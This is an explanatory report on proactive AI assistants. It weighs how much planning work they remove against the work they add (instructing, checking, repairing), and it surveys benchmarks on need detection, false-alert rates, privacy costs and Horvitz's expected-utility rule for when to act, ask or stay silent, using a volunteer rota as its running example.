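# Proactive AI assistants: how much planning and oversight people can hand over

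## What proactive assistants do and what mental work they might take over

A proactive AI assistant starts useful work for a user without an explicit request for it. It reads the sources the user has connected, usually email, a calendar and some files, looks for something that needs doing, and then prepares material, makes a suggestion or acts. The chatbots most people know, by contrast, produce nothing until someone types a message. In the second half of 2026, several companies, including Meta with Muse and OpenAI with dots, began to sell assistants that work unprompted. They advertise them as relief from the planning and remembering that daily life requires.

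Delegation means giving a system authority to carry out a task with some discretion over how. It removes some mental work but adds other work, so it is hard to say how much relief people get. Someone has to explain what matters, answer the assistant's questions, check its work and correct its mistakes.

### Who notices the need

The word "proactive" has no settled meaning. *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) criticises researchers and companies for applying it to plain reminders and recommendation lists, which work quite differently from a system that anticipates a goal and acts on it. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines behaviour as proactive if it anticipates a need and tries to meet it without a request.

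Reactive chatbots, rule-based automation and proactive assistants differ in who or what identifies a need, and when. With a reactive chatbot, the user notices the need and types. With rule-based automation, such as an email filter or an alert half an hour before each meeting, a person foresaw the need and wrote it down as a condition, and the rule fires exactly when that condition holds. A proactive assistant has to find the need in a large amount of material where nobody has marked it, so it can catch a problem no one foresaw but can also raise one that doesn't exist.

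Real products combine these categories. One use that OpenAI lists for dots is watching property websites for a flat within the user's budget, which is a long-running request. Another is noticing that a television the user bought weeks ago now costs $300 less and looking up the shop's price-match policy, which is fully proactive.

The same list includes a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event, which this report uses as its main example. Suppose an organiser runs a Saturday book sale with twelve helpers. On Wednesday, one of them mentions in the last line of an email about something else that she has to leave the sale at noon. The rota has her on the cash desk until two, when the only other helper who has handled the cash before arrives.

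Oh and colleagues distinguish three levels of intervention depth, which is how far the assistant goes by itself. At the first, *prepare*, the assistant gathers or organises material without showing it or changing anything. For example, it works out who is free at noon and keeps the list ready. At *suggest*, it shows the organiser a new rota to review. At *execute*, it writes to the helpers and changes the rota without further confirmation.

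They also distinguish three triggers that can start the search for useful work. One is a request from the user, as when the organiser asks for a printable rota and the assistant finds the clash while making it. Another is an outside event, such as the arrival of the helper's email. The third is the assistant's own review, such as a nightly check of everything due that week. This review can find problems that no single message reveals, but it uses computing time even when there is nothing to find. Any trigger can be combined with any depth. A nightly review that ends in execution leaves the organiser with the least to do and the fewest chances to spot a mistake.

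Proactive assistants have been proposed and disputed for about thirty years. *Having Lunch Now* (Abbas, Wohn and colleagues, 2026) traces the dispute to two computer scientists of the 1990s. Pattie Maes argued that software was becoming so complex that overloaded users would have to delegate to personalised, long-lived, proactive agents. Ben Shneiderman wanted interfaces that people manipulate directly, so that they understand what they see, can predict what the system will do and remain responsible for the outcome. Eric Horvitz later called the choice a "false dichotomy". His Lookout system picked out possible appointments from email and let the user confirm or refine them, and he proposed a rule for deciding when such a system should act. Muse and dots are the kind of agent Maes described, but both ask before they spend money, which preserves some of the user control Shneiderman wanted.

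### The four parts of cognitive labour

Fixing the rota is mostly cognitive labour, which is what sociologists call the mental work of running a life or a job. *The Cognitive Dimension of Household Labor* (Daminger, 2019), based on 70 interviews with members of 35 couples, divides this work into four parts: anticipating a need, identifying options for meeting it, deciding among them, and monitoring the results.

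She describes the method in *How Couples Share “Cognitive Labor” and Why it Matters*, an essay for the magazine Behavioral Scientist. Each parent logged every decision outside paid work for 24 hours, then answered her questions about the entries. In an example of anticipation, one mother, Chelsea, noticed that her toddler was waking earlier each morning and foresaw that she would lose sleep herself. Chelsea asked friends online, learned of clocks that turn green when a child may get up, compared models and prices, and chose one. Then she watched whether it worked, and had to judge whether a partial improvement was good enough to stop looking.

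The parts of cognitive labour differ in how much they burden a person. A couple can postpone an important decision until a convenient evening and talk it through, whereas anticipation happens in one person's head, at no fixed time, and interferes with work and rest. In Daminger's sample, women did more of the cognitive labour in 26 of 32 different-sex couples, and their share was largest in anticipating and monitoring. Couples mostly made decisions together. Both parents could explain their choice of daycare, but in nearly all cases the mother had started the search, made a shortlist and invited the father to tour the finalists.

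A user who approves an assistant's proposal is in much the same position as those fathers. Approving takes little effort and carries formal power, since people can defend their own preferences when they decide. But someone else has already chosen the options. If the assistant doesn't suggest splitting the cash-desk shift between two people, the organiser is unlikely to think of it while looking at three other alternatives.

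The sample was narrow (college-educated, married parents, mostly white or Asian) and the interviews left out paid work, so applying the scheme to a book sale or an office goes beyond what was studied. There is better evidence that the load matters. In a survey of 322 mothers, *Cognitive household labor* reports that an unequal split of cognitive labour was associated with stress, depression and burnout, while the split of physical chores was linked only to relationship quality. These are correlations in mothers' own accounts, and they don't establish whether software could lift the burden. Daminger thought modest measures could lift part of it, such as well-timed reminders from a school or clinic, which already take over some anticipation.

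The table below splits the rota problem into steps. Sending the messages is clerical work, so it falls outside Daminger's four parts, but it is the first step that affects other people.

| Step in the rota example | Part of cognitive labour | New work that can land on the organiser |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the clash | Anticipate | Reading the alert, which may be false |
| Establish what a good rota needs: skills, preferences, promises | Identify options | Explaining things she has never written down |
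| Work out possible swaps | Identify options | Reading and comparing them |
| Choose one | Decide | Judging a shortlist she did not draw up |
| Obtain authority to act | Decide | Answering a request, or setting a rule beforehand |
| Message the helpers and change the rota | None | Answering helpers who write to her instead |
| Follow the replies | Monitor | Making sure that silence does not pass for consent |
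| Confirm the final rota | Monitor | Checking it, and repairing what is wrong |

Users can authorize an assistant's actions individually or by type. In an approval request, the assistant pauses and asks the user to allow a particular action. A standing permission is a rule the user sets in advance that lets the assistant take a type of action without asking each time.

### Net load

The right-hand column is the reason for counting in net terms. Net load is the mental work that remains with the user after delegation, and it includes the work that delegation itself creates. The saving is then

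*saving = work removed − (instructing + interruption + approving + checking + repairing)*

and it can be negative. Oh and colleagues make the same point about unrequested help in particular: irrelevant suggestions, bad timing and poor results impose costs of review and correction that can exceed the benefit.

Some invented figures show how the terms interact. Say the clash would take the organiser 45 minutes to sort out unaided. The assistant does all of it, and she spends 5 minutes reading and approving the proposal, 10 checking the shifts against what she knows of the helpers, and 5 getting back into the grant application that the alert interrupted. She saves 25 minutes. If the assistant has also told the wrong person to stay at home, and putting that right takes half an hour of telephone calls, she ends up 5 minutes worse off. An error of that size in one case out of five would still leave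 an average saving of 19 minutes. So the frequency of repairs matters as much as their cost, and a user can learn that frequency only by checking for a while. She could drop the checking and save ten more minutes each time. That is over-reliance if checking would have shown the result to be wrong. (The account covers only her own work. Twelve helpers who have to read and answer messages are carrying some as well.)

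The best measurements are of instructing, and they come from ordinary chatbots. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered studies with 2,691 people on small tasks such as arithmetic, spell-checking and short summaries. In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone or with a chatbot, and asked a separate group to predict the result. That group expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task. It saved 7.5 seconds, which was not reliably distinguishable from zero. Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, and dealing with the answer took another 37.6. On the easier versions of the tasks, people were 10 seconds slower with the chatbot.

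Every task in those studies takes under five minutes unaided, so the figures are weak evidence about a job like the rota, where there is far more work to remove. They do show that when an assistant starts the work itself, the user avoids most of the prompting but still has to read the output. Reading may well take longer, because a user who hasn't asked a question must first find out what the answer is about.

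In the second study, people who worked with the chatbot saved almost no time but rated their mental effort 0.62 points lower on a seven-point scale. The predictors had expected a drop of 0.90 points. In the first study, where people chose whether to use the chatbot, those who worked alone reported slightly less effort. The second result is the better guide because that study assigned people at random. An assistant might therefore reduce mental effort without saving time, and measuring only time would miss that benefit.

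### What load is and how to measure it

Psychologists who study learning distinguish two kinds of load on working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the task, mainly the number of elements a person has to consider together. Extraneous load comes from the way information reaches the person, and includes the work of sorting, switching, filtering and searching for the relevant line. *The evolution of cognitive load theory and its application to medical education* explains that the two loads add up, and that performance suffers when their sum exceeds what working memory can hold.

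The rota's intrinsic load comes from the way moving a helper to fill one slot empties another, within limits set by who can do what. An experienced organiser feels less of this load because she thinks in familiar patterns ("the Saturday regulars"), while a newcomer sees twelve separate people. The extraneous load comes from having availability scattered over emails, a group chat and a spreadsheet. An assistant can reduce both kinds of load. It can also add extraneous load by explaining a two-person swap in six paragraphs or by bringing up the car park while she is thinking about the cash desk.

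Researchers usually measure mental workload with a questionnaire. On the NASA Task Load Index, which Hart and Staveland developed in the 1980s, people rate several aspects of their workload. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly a tenth of the 2024 papers at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, used it. On shorter scales, people give a single rating of mental effort from one to nine. Longer scales are meant to separate the kinds of load. In *Better together?*, for example, people rate how complex the content was and, in other items, how unclear the instructions were. All of these scales depend on memory, since people normally answer after the task, and when and how often they are asked seems to affect their answers.

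A second method is to give people an extra task to do at the same time, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds. Slow reactions suggest that the main task leaves little spare capacity. This method measures load as it occurs, but the extra task adds to that load, and slow reactions alone don't show whether the difficulty came from the problem or from how it was presented. Brain recordings and eye tracking can also measure load, but they are impractical for someone organising a book sale at home.

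The newest method estimates load from transcripts. *Precision Proactivity* (Lepine, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied 34 finance professionals who valued a company with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The researchers estimated intrinsic load by scoring the complexity of each subtask in the valuation, and extraneous load by measuring how far the model's replies failed to connect with the subtasks the user had raised. Across 1,178 observations, higher extraneous load was associated with poorer work, and this association was about three times as strong as the one for intrinsic load. Of the specific model behaviours tested, bringing in a different subtask was most strongly linked to low-quality work. Less experienced professionals showed a larger drop in quality.

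That result should worry anyone who designs assistants to offer things unprompted. But it is observational, and a person who understands valuation poorly may both hold a muddled conversation and write a weak report. Lepine and colleagues call their figures proxies for load, not measurements of what people felt. Transcripts also record only what people typed, so they would miss an organiser lying awake wondering whether the new rota will work.

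A more basic problem with most of these instruments is that they require a task with a beginning and an end, and anticipation has neither. *Parenting stress spirals and a gendered labour division over the Christmas holidays* notes that people recall cognitive labour badly because it runs in the background of other activities, and that surveys often miss gaps between partners that interviews reveal. Zargham and colleagues point out that researchers have validated the common usability questionnaires only for reactive systems. Existing measures therefore capture anticipation worst, although it is the part of the work that makers of proactive assistants most want to take over. Measuring it would probably require questioning the same people repeatedly over weeks, with and without the assistant.

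### The products of late 2026

OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running a personal agent on one's own device, came before the commercial products. It was popular with programmers but had not caught on widely when Muse appeared, according to Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026). The investor and blogger M.G. Siegler gives the start-up Instinct much of the credit for the wave that followed. In *Profoundly Proactive* (2026), he recalls that it messaged users from the start to tell them what it could do, which helped people who would not have known what to ask. Instinct works through iMessage and WhatsApp, and new users join by invitation or from a waiting list. According to company figures in an Economist article that Hindustan Times carried in October, user numbers were growing by about 10% a day, around half of those who signed up still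 used it weekly after the first month, and about 40% connected a credit card within three weeks.

Meta launched Muse on September 8, 2026. Meta (2026) describes it as an agent that "proactively helps with people's goals and suggests ideas", and people can also tell it what needs doing. Each user's agent runs on a virtual machine, a separate computer in Meta's cloud with its own browser. Infobae's *Muse, app de IA de Meta, superó los 10 millones de descargas* (2026) reports estimates from the data firm Sensor Tower that the app had 10.9 million downloads in its first 40 days, nearly all in the United States, and 2.5 million daily users on October 16. Of new American users, 30% were still active after seven days and 23% after fourteen, compared with 19% and 16% for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok combined. Meta was spending an estimated 39% of its October advertising budget on promoting the app.

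OpenAI followed with its agent, dots, on September 29. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* (2026) reported that dots went first to Pro and Business Premium subscribers and that OpenAI's pitch emphasised office work. It also named Google's Gemini Spark as a competitor. The Economist's article describes both companies' agents as aimed more at business than at consumers. In December OpenAI extended dots to its cheaper Plus plan worldwide and to Europe, switched them on by default for large organisations, and said they now ask less often for permission the user has already given.

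None of these uptake figures measures mental load. OpenAI's December announcement lists many tasks that dots can take on but includes no measurement of how much thinking their users still do. Siegler's belief that saving even five minutes per task soon adds up is one enthusiast's impression of his own use.

People may keep using an assistant that makes more work than it saves, so retention, the most tempting substitute, may be misleading. In the third study by Yu and colleagues, some participants began with a chatbot and others began alone, and then everyone could choose whether to use it. Those who had begun with the chatbot used it on 44.5% of the later, easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others. They were also more inclined to think it was faster, though on average it saved neither time nor effort on such tasks. The experiment covered minutes of use, not months with Muse, but it shows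 that people can return to a tool that isn't helping them and would look satisfied if judged by retention.

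## Noticing needs and watching for events

A proactive assistant has to find a need before it can act on it. At the book sale, that means connecting the last line of an email with a rota the email never mentions. If the assistant misses the connection, it won't propose a swap, and the organiser won't know there was anything to propose.

### How an assistant finds unrequested work

Some assistants receive a stream of events from connected apps. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated phone that gives the assistant the full text of every incoming message and a record of what the user does in each app. Other assistants read the screen. For *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) took one screenshot per second of volunteers' computers and recorded the application name and window title. For the rota, an assistant connected to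 the organiser's mailbox could read about the helper's early departure as soon as the email arrived. An assistant that reads the screen would learn of it only once the organiser had opened the email and scrolled to the end.

The assistant also keeps a memory of the user, because new messages rarely include all the context needed to understand them. Tang and colleagues compared several kinds of memory. One stores each past event as a short text and, when something new happens, retrieves the five most similar events. Another arranges the user's habits as a network of linked facts. The network raised accuracy at judging when the user wanted help from 53.7% to 60.1%, while retrieval raised it to 55.0%. For the book sale, it would help the assistant to remember that only two of the twelve helpers have ever handled the cash.

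Next, a language model receives the new item and the relevant memories and judges whether something needs doing. To find the clash, it has to combine the email, the rota and its stored memory of who can run the cash desk. Without that memory, the assistant would correctly report a two-hour gap but might suggest a free helper who can't run the desk.

Finally, the assistant ranks what it has found. On the same Wednesday it may also have noticed an expiring parking permit, an unanswered invitation and a cheaper printer cartridge. It should weigh how likely each need is to be real, how soon it is due and what happens if nobody deals with it. The clash should come first on all three counts. If it appears ninth in a daily summary, the organiser may not read that far.

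### Waiting for something the user has named

Noticing the clash differs from watching for a reply, though product descriptions often combine the two. In a long-running request, such as the search for a flat, the user has already stated the condition, so the assistant only has to keep looking and recognise the event. The rota problem involves both, because the assistant has to notice the clash, ask another helper to take the cash desk, and then watch for his reply.

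The two jobs also fail in different ways. An assistant may infer a need that the user doesn't have. When it watches for an event, it can react late, react to the wrong event or stop watching too soon, but the user can at least compare the result with what she asked for.

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can watch for events, using 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, including an email service, a calendar and a share-trading site. A script changes each site over ten minutes, and the agent has to respond when a specified condition is met, for example by applying for a job as soon as an advertisement mentions a particular skill. In 20 of the tasks the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end.

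The best of three models, GPT-5.4, completed 75% of the tasks. It succeeded in 92% of those where watching the page was enough, but in only 50% of those where it had to open messages or take some other action. For example, if a helper wrote "actually, I can't" at the bottom of a long reply, the agent would have to open the message to see it. Opening messages can also have side effects. In one task, the user tells the agent to watch only the sidebar of a chat program, because opening a conversation would show the sender that someone had read it.

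The results depended a lot on how the agent waited. In one version, GPT-5.4 chose how many seconds to pause before looking again. It often paused for only five or ten seconds, or not at all, and sometimes gave up early and reported that it hadn't found the message. In the other version, a small program compared the page with an earlier copy every second and called the model only when something had changed. Maldaner and colleagues then lengthened the tasks to as long as 40 minutes. The version with the small program completed 69 of them at a median cost of $0.48, while the version in which GPT-5.4 chose its own pauses completed 56 at a median cost of $4.65.

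Forty minutes is still short for a volunteer rota, where replies can take days. Oh and colleagues have built a test environment, Proactivity-Gym, whose scenarios cover seven to ten simulated days and include cases where the right response is to do nothing. Simulated days can test whether an agent keeps track of its tasks, but not whether a real service keeps a watch running for a week.

### How well models infer unstated needs

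Tests of need inference differ mainly in what they count as a need. Tang and colleagues count a moment as a need if the person turned to a chatbot at that point, and the model has to tell such moments from similar ones where the person carried on alone. Their data contain 28,528 events from more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by students, and about a quarter of the events involve a chatbot.

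Without extra training, the best model judged 64.4% of the moments correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. Most of the models offered help too readily. Qwen3-VL-Plus, for example, caught 97% of the needs, but nearly half of its alerts were false. The models were even worse at working out what kind of help the person wanted, such as looking something up or writing code. The best model identified the right category in only 38.2% of cases.

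Nathani and colleagues tested the whole sequence from observation to finished task in 143 scenarios. Their simulated user doesn't state her goals, and the assistant can only read information until she accepts a proposal. The best two models completed about 42% of the scenarios, but not consistently. Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded in at least one of four attempts in 60.8% of the scenarios, but in all four in only 18.2%.

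A typical error was to propose something too early. The simulated user sees only a shortened notification, while the assistant has read the whole email, so she ignores the proposal and goes to read the message herself. This happened with 23.4% of GPT-5's proposals and 74.7% of those from Gemma 3 4B, a small model that also looked up much less information before making a proposal. Similarly, an organiser who receives a new rota before she has read the helper's email would have to work out what the problem was before she could judge the solution.

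Users also leave needs unstated in the tasks they request. In *π-Bench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), simulated professionals in five occupations each bring 20 connected tasks to an agent and leave out some of what they want, such as a file format they chose weeks earlier. The agent gets credit for meeting such a requirement unprompted or for asking a question that reveals it. The simulated user eventually supplies anything the agent has missed, so researchers can score anticipation separately from the finished work.

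GPT-5.4 dealt with 67.0% of the hidden requirements on its own initiative and Kimi K2.5 with only 43.1%, yet their finished work met similar shares of the checklist, 65.6% and 61.6%. Someone who saw only the results would hardly notice that Kimi's user had to anticipate far more. The gap was widest when agents prepared legal matters for handover. They usually drafted the document well but overlooked missing papers, obstacles and follow-up work. Models also seldom asked useful questions, and their questions drew out only 8% to 12% of the hidden requirements.

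Another kind of need appears just as a task seems finished. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who has finished planning an event and mentions that she will load her hatchback after work. Suggesting that she pack the car in reverse order, so that what she needs first comes out first, would be more useful than politely wishing her luck. Across 198 written dialogues, the best of 16 models passed 37.2% of these end-of-task tests, and 14 of the models passed fewer than 20%.

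Those scores reflect more than ability. Qwen3.5-397B passed 72.9% of the tests early in a conversation, where a single detail implied a need, but only 17.0% after the user had signalled she was done. Harfi and colleagues suspect that models differ partly in whether they volunteer anything at that point. Human raters preferred the proactive replies in 80% of 144 comparisons, leaving out ties. But they judged individual replies, and someone who likes one unprompted suggestion may not want them throughout the day.

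An assistant can also prepare for future needs by asking about lasting preferences. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives 20 simulated users 284 preferences that the users never volunteer, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. The agent can ask about these preferences during ordinary tasks. Later it has to act while the user is offline, for example by answering an invitation.

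Eight models got 15.0% to 23.7% of the later tasks right, compared with 82.5% to 96.7% when the researchers supplied the relevant preference. The low scores are partly by design, because the researchers kept only tasks that an agent tended to get wrong without knowing the preference. Encouraging the models to ask made little difference, which is more telling. When told to ask one such question in every session, seven of the eight models largely complied, but only 6% to 10% of their questions matched a hidden preference. The rota assistant could fail in the same way if it asked what colour the organiser likes her spreadsheets but never learned that she won't ask the same helper to change shifts twice.

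| Benchmark | Models tested | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.4% of moments judged correctly without extra training (DeepSeek-V3.2) |
| Nathani and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B | 42.1% of scenarios completed (Gemini 3 Flash) |
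| *π-Bench* | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.7, Kimi K2.5, Seed2.0 Pro, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 Plus | 67.0% of hidden requirements met or drawn out (GPT-5.4) |
| Harfi and colleagues | 16 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5-397B | 37.2% of end-of-task tests passed (GPT-5.5) |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus, MiniMax M2.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.1% of later tasks right without being given the preference (Claude Opus 4.7) |
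| Maldaner and colleagues | GPT-5.4, GPT-4o, Qwen 3.5 9B | 75% of watching tasks completed (GPT-5.4) |

The newest models tested in these papers are from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and companies have since released stronger ones. The scores are therefore a better guide to the kinds of errors to expect than to how often current assistants make them.

### Why rare needs produce many false alerts

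Even a good detector can be a nuisance when real needs are rare. Suppose an assistant examines 200 moments in a day (an email arriving, a file changing, a meeting ending) and 4 of them hold a real need. The assistant catches 75% of the needs and wrongly fires on 5% of the other moments:

*useful alerts = 0.75 × 4 = 3*

*useless alerts = 0.05 × 196 = 9.8, or about 10*

The user gets about 13 alerts, of which 3 are useful. The detector is wrong about only a small share of ordinary moments, but these outnumber needs 49 to 1. For half of the alerts to be useful, the detector would have to fire on no more than 1.5% of ordinary moments while still catching 3 of the 4 needs.

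Overall accuracy is misleading here. This detector judges about 95% of moments correctly, but a detector that never fired would be right 98% of the time and help nobody.

The same arithmetic applies to the results from Tang and colleagues. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 81.1% of the needs, and 60.8% of its alerts were correct. These figures imply that about half of the test moments were needs and that the model sent alerts during roughly 52% of the rest. At that rate, the day with 200 moments would bring 3 useful alerts and about 100 useless ones. That forecast is too pessimistic, because the researchers deliberately chose ordinary moments that resembled needs, and much of a real day is easier to dismiss. Still, a buyer can't learn how often an assistant will interrupt her needlessly from a test with equal numbers of each.

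Developers can reduce false alerts by making the assistant fire only when the evidence is strong, but then it will miss more needs.

### Missed needs

In the example, the assistant also misses one need a day. The user sees the ten useless alerts and will probably complain about them, but she can't count the missed need because the assistant produces nothing when it misses one. If the company adjusts the assistant based on which alerts people dismiss, it will learn a lot about false alarms and almost nothing about missed needs.

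An assistant's omission matters more when nobody else is checking. An organiser who still reads all her email may catch the helper's line about leaving the cash desk at noon, in which case the assistant's failure to mention it does no harm. Once she relies on the assistant to tell her about problems, she skims her email or stops reading it, and she may also lose the habit of remembering such things herself. She would then find out on Saturday, when the helper gets ready to leave. If the assistant reports nothing all week, she can't tell whether nothing went wrong or it missed a problem.

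Failures in watching for a stated event can be just as hard to notice. If the agent stops early without saying so, the organiser may assume that nobody has replied. This is easier to prevent than a missed need, because the product can show a list of active watches and the time of the last check, but it can't list needs that the assistant hasn't inferred.

Researchers can count the needs an assistant misses in a simulation because they put the needs there themselves. In Tang and colleagues' data, which come from real records, a need appears only if the person asked a chatbot for help, so a problem that both the person and the software overlooked is recorded as an ordinary moment. To estimate her assistant's miss rate, a user would have to check a sample of her own messages, perhaps a week's worth, for needs and compare them with what the assistant told her. The time and mental effort this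 takes count toward the net load.

### What noticing costs in personal data

The two jobs require very different access. An assistant can watch a shop's price using one public web page, but it needs the whole mailbox to find the rota clash, because the relevant line is in an email about something else. The organiser can't limit access to messages about the book sale because nobody has sorted them. The assistant therefore also reads about her health and money, as well as what other people have written to her, which raises questions about their data as well as hers.

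Reading the screen collects even more data. At one screenshot per second, an hour at the computer produces 3,600 images. Tang and colleagues excluded sensitive applications such as banking. A vision model then flagged names, passwords and other private details in the recordings, volunteers decided what to keep, blur or delete, and fixed rules searched for anything that remained. Manual review was reasonable for a month-long study, but few people would check their screenshots every evening to save mental effort. The filtering also removed some situations where people might most want help, so the results may not apply to medical or financial matters.

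Memory adds to the exposure because it turns scattered messages into a lasting profile. Better noticing also creates demand for more data. When Tang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 741 examples of real behaviour, its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 74.0%, while the same number of artificial examples raised it only to 62.1%. Asking users directly also carries risk. Wu and colleagues warn that a system rewarded for learning preferences could ask intrusive questions, and they think users should be able to change and delete what it has stored.

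Nathani and colleagues argue that software which constantly observes people should run on their own devices. But the three models small enough to be candidates for this completed between 3.0% and 18.5% of the scenarios, compared with about 42% for the best large ones. The researchers suggest a compromise in which a small model observes on the phone and a larger one in the cloud takes over only after the user accepts a proposal. Their data give this some support, since users accepted 63.7% of the proposals from the best small model, which then often failed to carry them out. But they haven't tested the combination, and the larger model would still receive whatever data it needed for each accepted task.

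### Does past behaviour reveal needs or only habits?

One objection to predicting needs from past behaviour is that it finds habits instead, and the real-world data partly support this. A model trained on the moments when students opened a chatbot learns when they tend to open it, which may not be when they need help. In its training data, a student who opens the chatbot out of boredom is an example of need, while one who struggles alone for an hour is an example of no need. The habit itself can also be the problem. If the organiser always fixes the rota late on Friday, an assistant that has learned her routine will have help ready on Friday night, after the helpers have made their plans.

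Habits can be good evidence of how someone wants a need met, even if they are poor evidence that the need exists. *π-Bench* removed the earlier sessions from groups of connected tasks and found that agents' scores for anticipating hidden requirements fell by 9.5 points on average. But many of those requirements were working conventions, and knowing how a user likes her files named doesn't help an assistant notice that a cash desk will be empty.

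A better reply is that many needs follow from present facts, without any pattern in the past. The rota clash is a contradiction between an email and a spreadsheet, and an assistant could find it on its first day. The models that Harfi and colleagues tested had no history of the user at all, and the best still passed nearly three-quarters of the tests that turned on a single detail. (An AI model wrote the scoring rules for those tests, so some of the "needs" are only what another model thought the user would want.)

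The assistant can also ask users about their preferences. Wu and colleagues found that models usually acted correctly on a preference once they had it, so most of the difficulty was in choosing what to ask. They also point out that real preferences change and conflict, so even a good answer can go out of date.

The objection is therefore strongest against systems that learn from activity logs when to step in, and much weaker against those that look for contradictions in a user's records. But a contradiction between two documents only makes it probable that the user needs help. The organiser may have decided days ago to close the cash desk at noon and put out an honesty box, without telling anyone.

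## Deciding whether to act, ask or stay silent

An assistant that has found the gap on the cash desk can change the rota, ask the organiser about it or stay silent. It can't be certain that she wants help. If she has already decided to use an honesty box, changing the rota will confuse the helpers and she will have to undo the change. If she has no such plan and the assistant stays silent, she will have to fill the gap herself, assuming she notices it.

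*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed the best-known rule for this choice. The system estimates how likely the user is to want a service, calculates the expected value to that user of acting, asking and staying silent, and picks the option with the highest value.

### The expected-utility rule

Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the help, given what the assistant has observed. Horvitz assigns a utility, a number for how good the result is for the user, to each combination of what the system does and what the user wants. The expected utilities of acting and of staying silent are

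*EU(act) = p × U(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × U(act, unwanted)*

*EU(silent) = p × U(silent, wanted) + (1 − p) × U(silent, unwanted)*

On a graph with *p* along the bottom, each of these is a straight line, and acting is better to the right of the point where they cross. Call the amount that acting adds when the user wants help the *gain*, and the amount it costs when she doesn't the *loss*. Setting the two expressions equal gives

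*threshold = loss ÷ (gain + loss)*

Minutes of the user's time are a convenient unit for comparing the outcomes. Suppose that changing the rota unasked saves the organiser 10 minutes if she wanted the change, but takes 40 minutes of her time if she didn't, because she has to apologise to people and put the old shifts back. Staying silent counts as zero. The threshold for acting is then 40 ÷ (10 + 40), or 80%. At 70% the assistant would probably be right, but it should still leave the rota alone, because over ten such cases it would on average save her 70 minutes and waste 120.

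Horvitz then adds asking as a third option. Suppose the organiser needs 1 minute to read and answer a question, whatever the answer.

| | She wants the help | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | saves 10 minutes | costs 40 minutes |
| Ask | saves 9 minutes | costs 1 minute |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 |

*EU(ask) = 10p − 1*

*EU(act) = 10p − 40(1 − p)*

Asking is better than staying silent when 10*p* exceeds 1, which means *p* is above 10%. Acting is better than asking when 40(1 − *p*), the expected time lost to a wrong action, is less than the 1 minute a question would take, which means *p* is above 97.5%. So the assistant should stay silent below 10%, ask between 10% and 97.5%, and act above that. At 90%, for example, acting saves 5 minutes on average and asking saves 8.

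A question takes more of the organiser's time if it interrupts her work on a grant application. If she needs 5 minutes to answer it and find her place again, the range for asking shrinks to 50–87.5%. At 8 minutes the range disappears, and the single threshold of 80% applies again.

| Cost of a question | Stay silent | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | below 10% | 10% to 97.5% | above 97.5% |
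| 5 minutes | below 50% | 50% to 87.5% | above 87.5% |
| 8 minutes or more | below 80% | never | above 80% |

When a question would be more disruptive, the assistant is therefore more likely to stay silent if it is unsure and to act without asking if it is fairly sure. Acting without asking is a bad result for the rota, because a question disrupts the organiser more when she is concentrating on something else, but a wrong shift change does just as much damage. If the assistant can hold the question until she has finished, it doesn't need to guess.

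Horvitz points out that the harm from unwanted help, or from failing to help, depends on the circumstances. An unwanted window does more harm when the user is concentrating, and less on a large screen where it covers nothing important. Failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry.

Urgency lowers the threshold for asking but not the threshold for acting unasked. If the organiser would otherwise overlook the gap and lose an hour on Saturday, asking is better than staying silent when the probability is above 1.4%. The assistant still shouldn't act unasked below 97.5%, because a question would prevent the lost hour just as well. If she can't answer in time, the assistant can only act or stay silent, and acting is better from about 36%.

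The calculation so far holds only if the assistant does the wanted task correctly. An assistant might be sure that the organiser wants the gap filled and still pick the wrong helper. If it gets one rota in twenty wrong, and each mistake wastes the same 40 minutes, its chance of a good result is at most 95%. If she would spot the mistake, the assistant should show her the change before making it.

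An assistant can also do less when it is unsure. When Lookout, Horvitz's email and calendar system, couldn't work out the time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user, who could close an unwanted view in seconds. A list of available helpers that the assistant prepares but doesn't show takes none of the organiser's time if she never needs it. Preparing something can therefore be worthwhile even when the chance that she'll need it is far too low to justify a message.

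### Where the probability comes from

Lookout got its probabilities from a text classifier trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar. Users could enter their own utilities or directly set the thresholds for asking and acting.

A language model can also output a probability, but when it outputs 98%, it may be right less often than that. If it is right only 70% of the time in such cases, acting loses the organiser 5 minutes on average, whereas asking would save her 6.

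An organiser who meets one rota clash a month can't easily check the figure either. At the 97.5% threshold, one action in 40 goes wrong. She would need more than three years to see 40 clashes, and even then she couldn't confidently tell an error rate of 1 in 40 from 1 in 20. A company can pool records from many users, but the average may not fit someone whose helpers are unusually touchy about their shifts.

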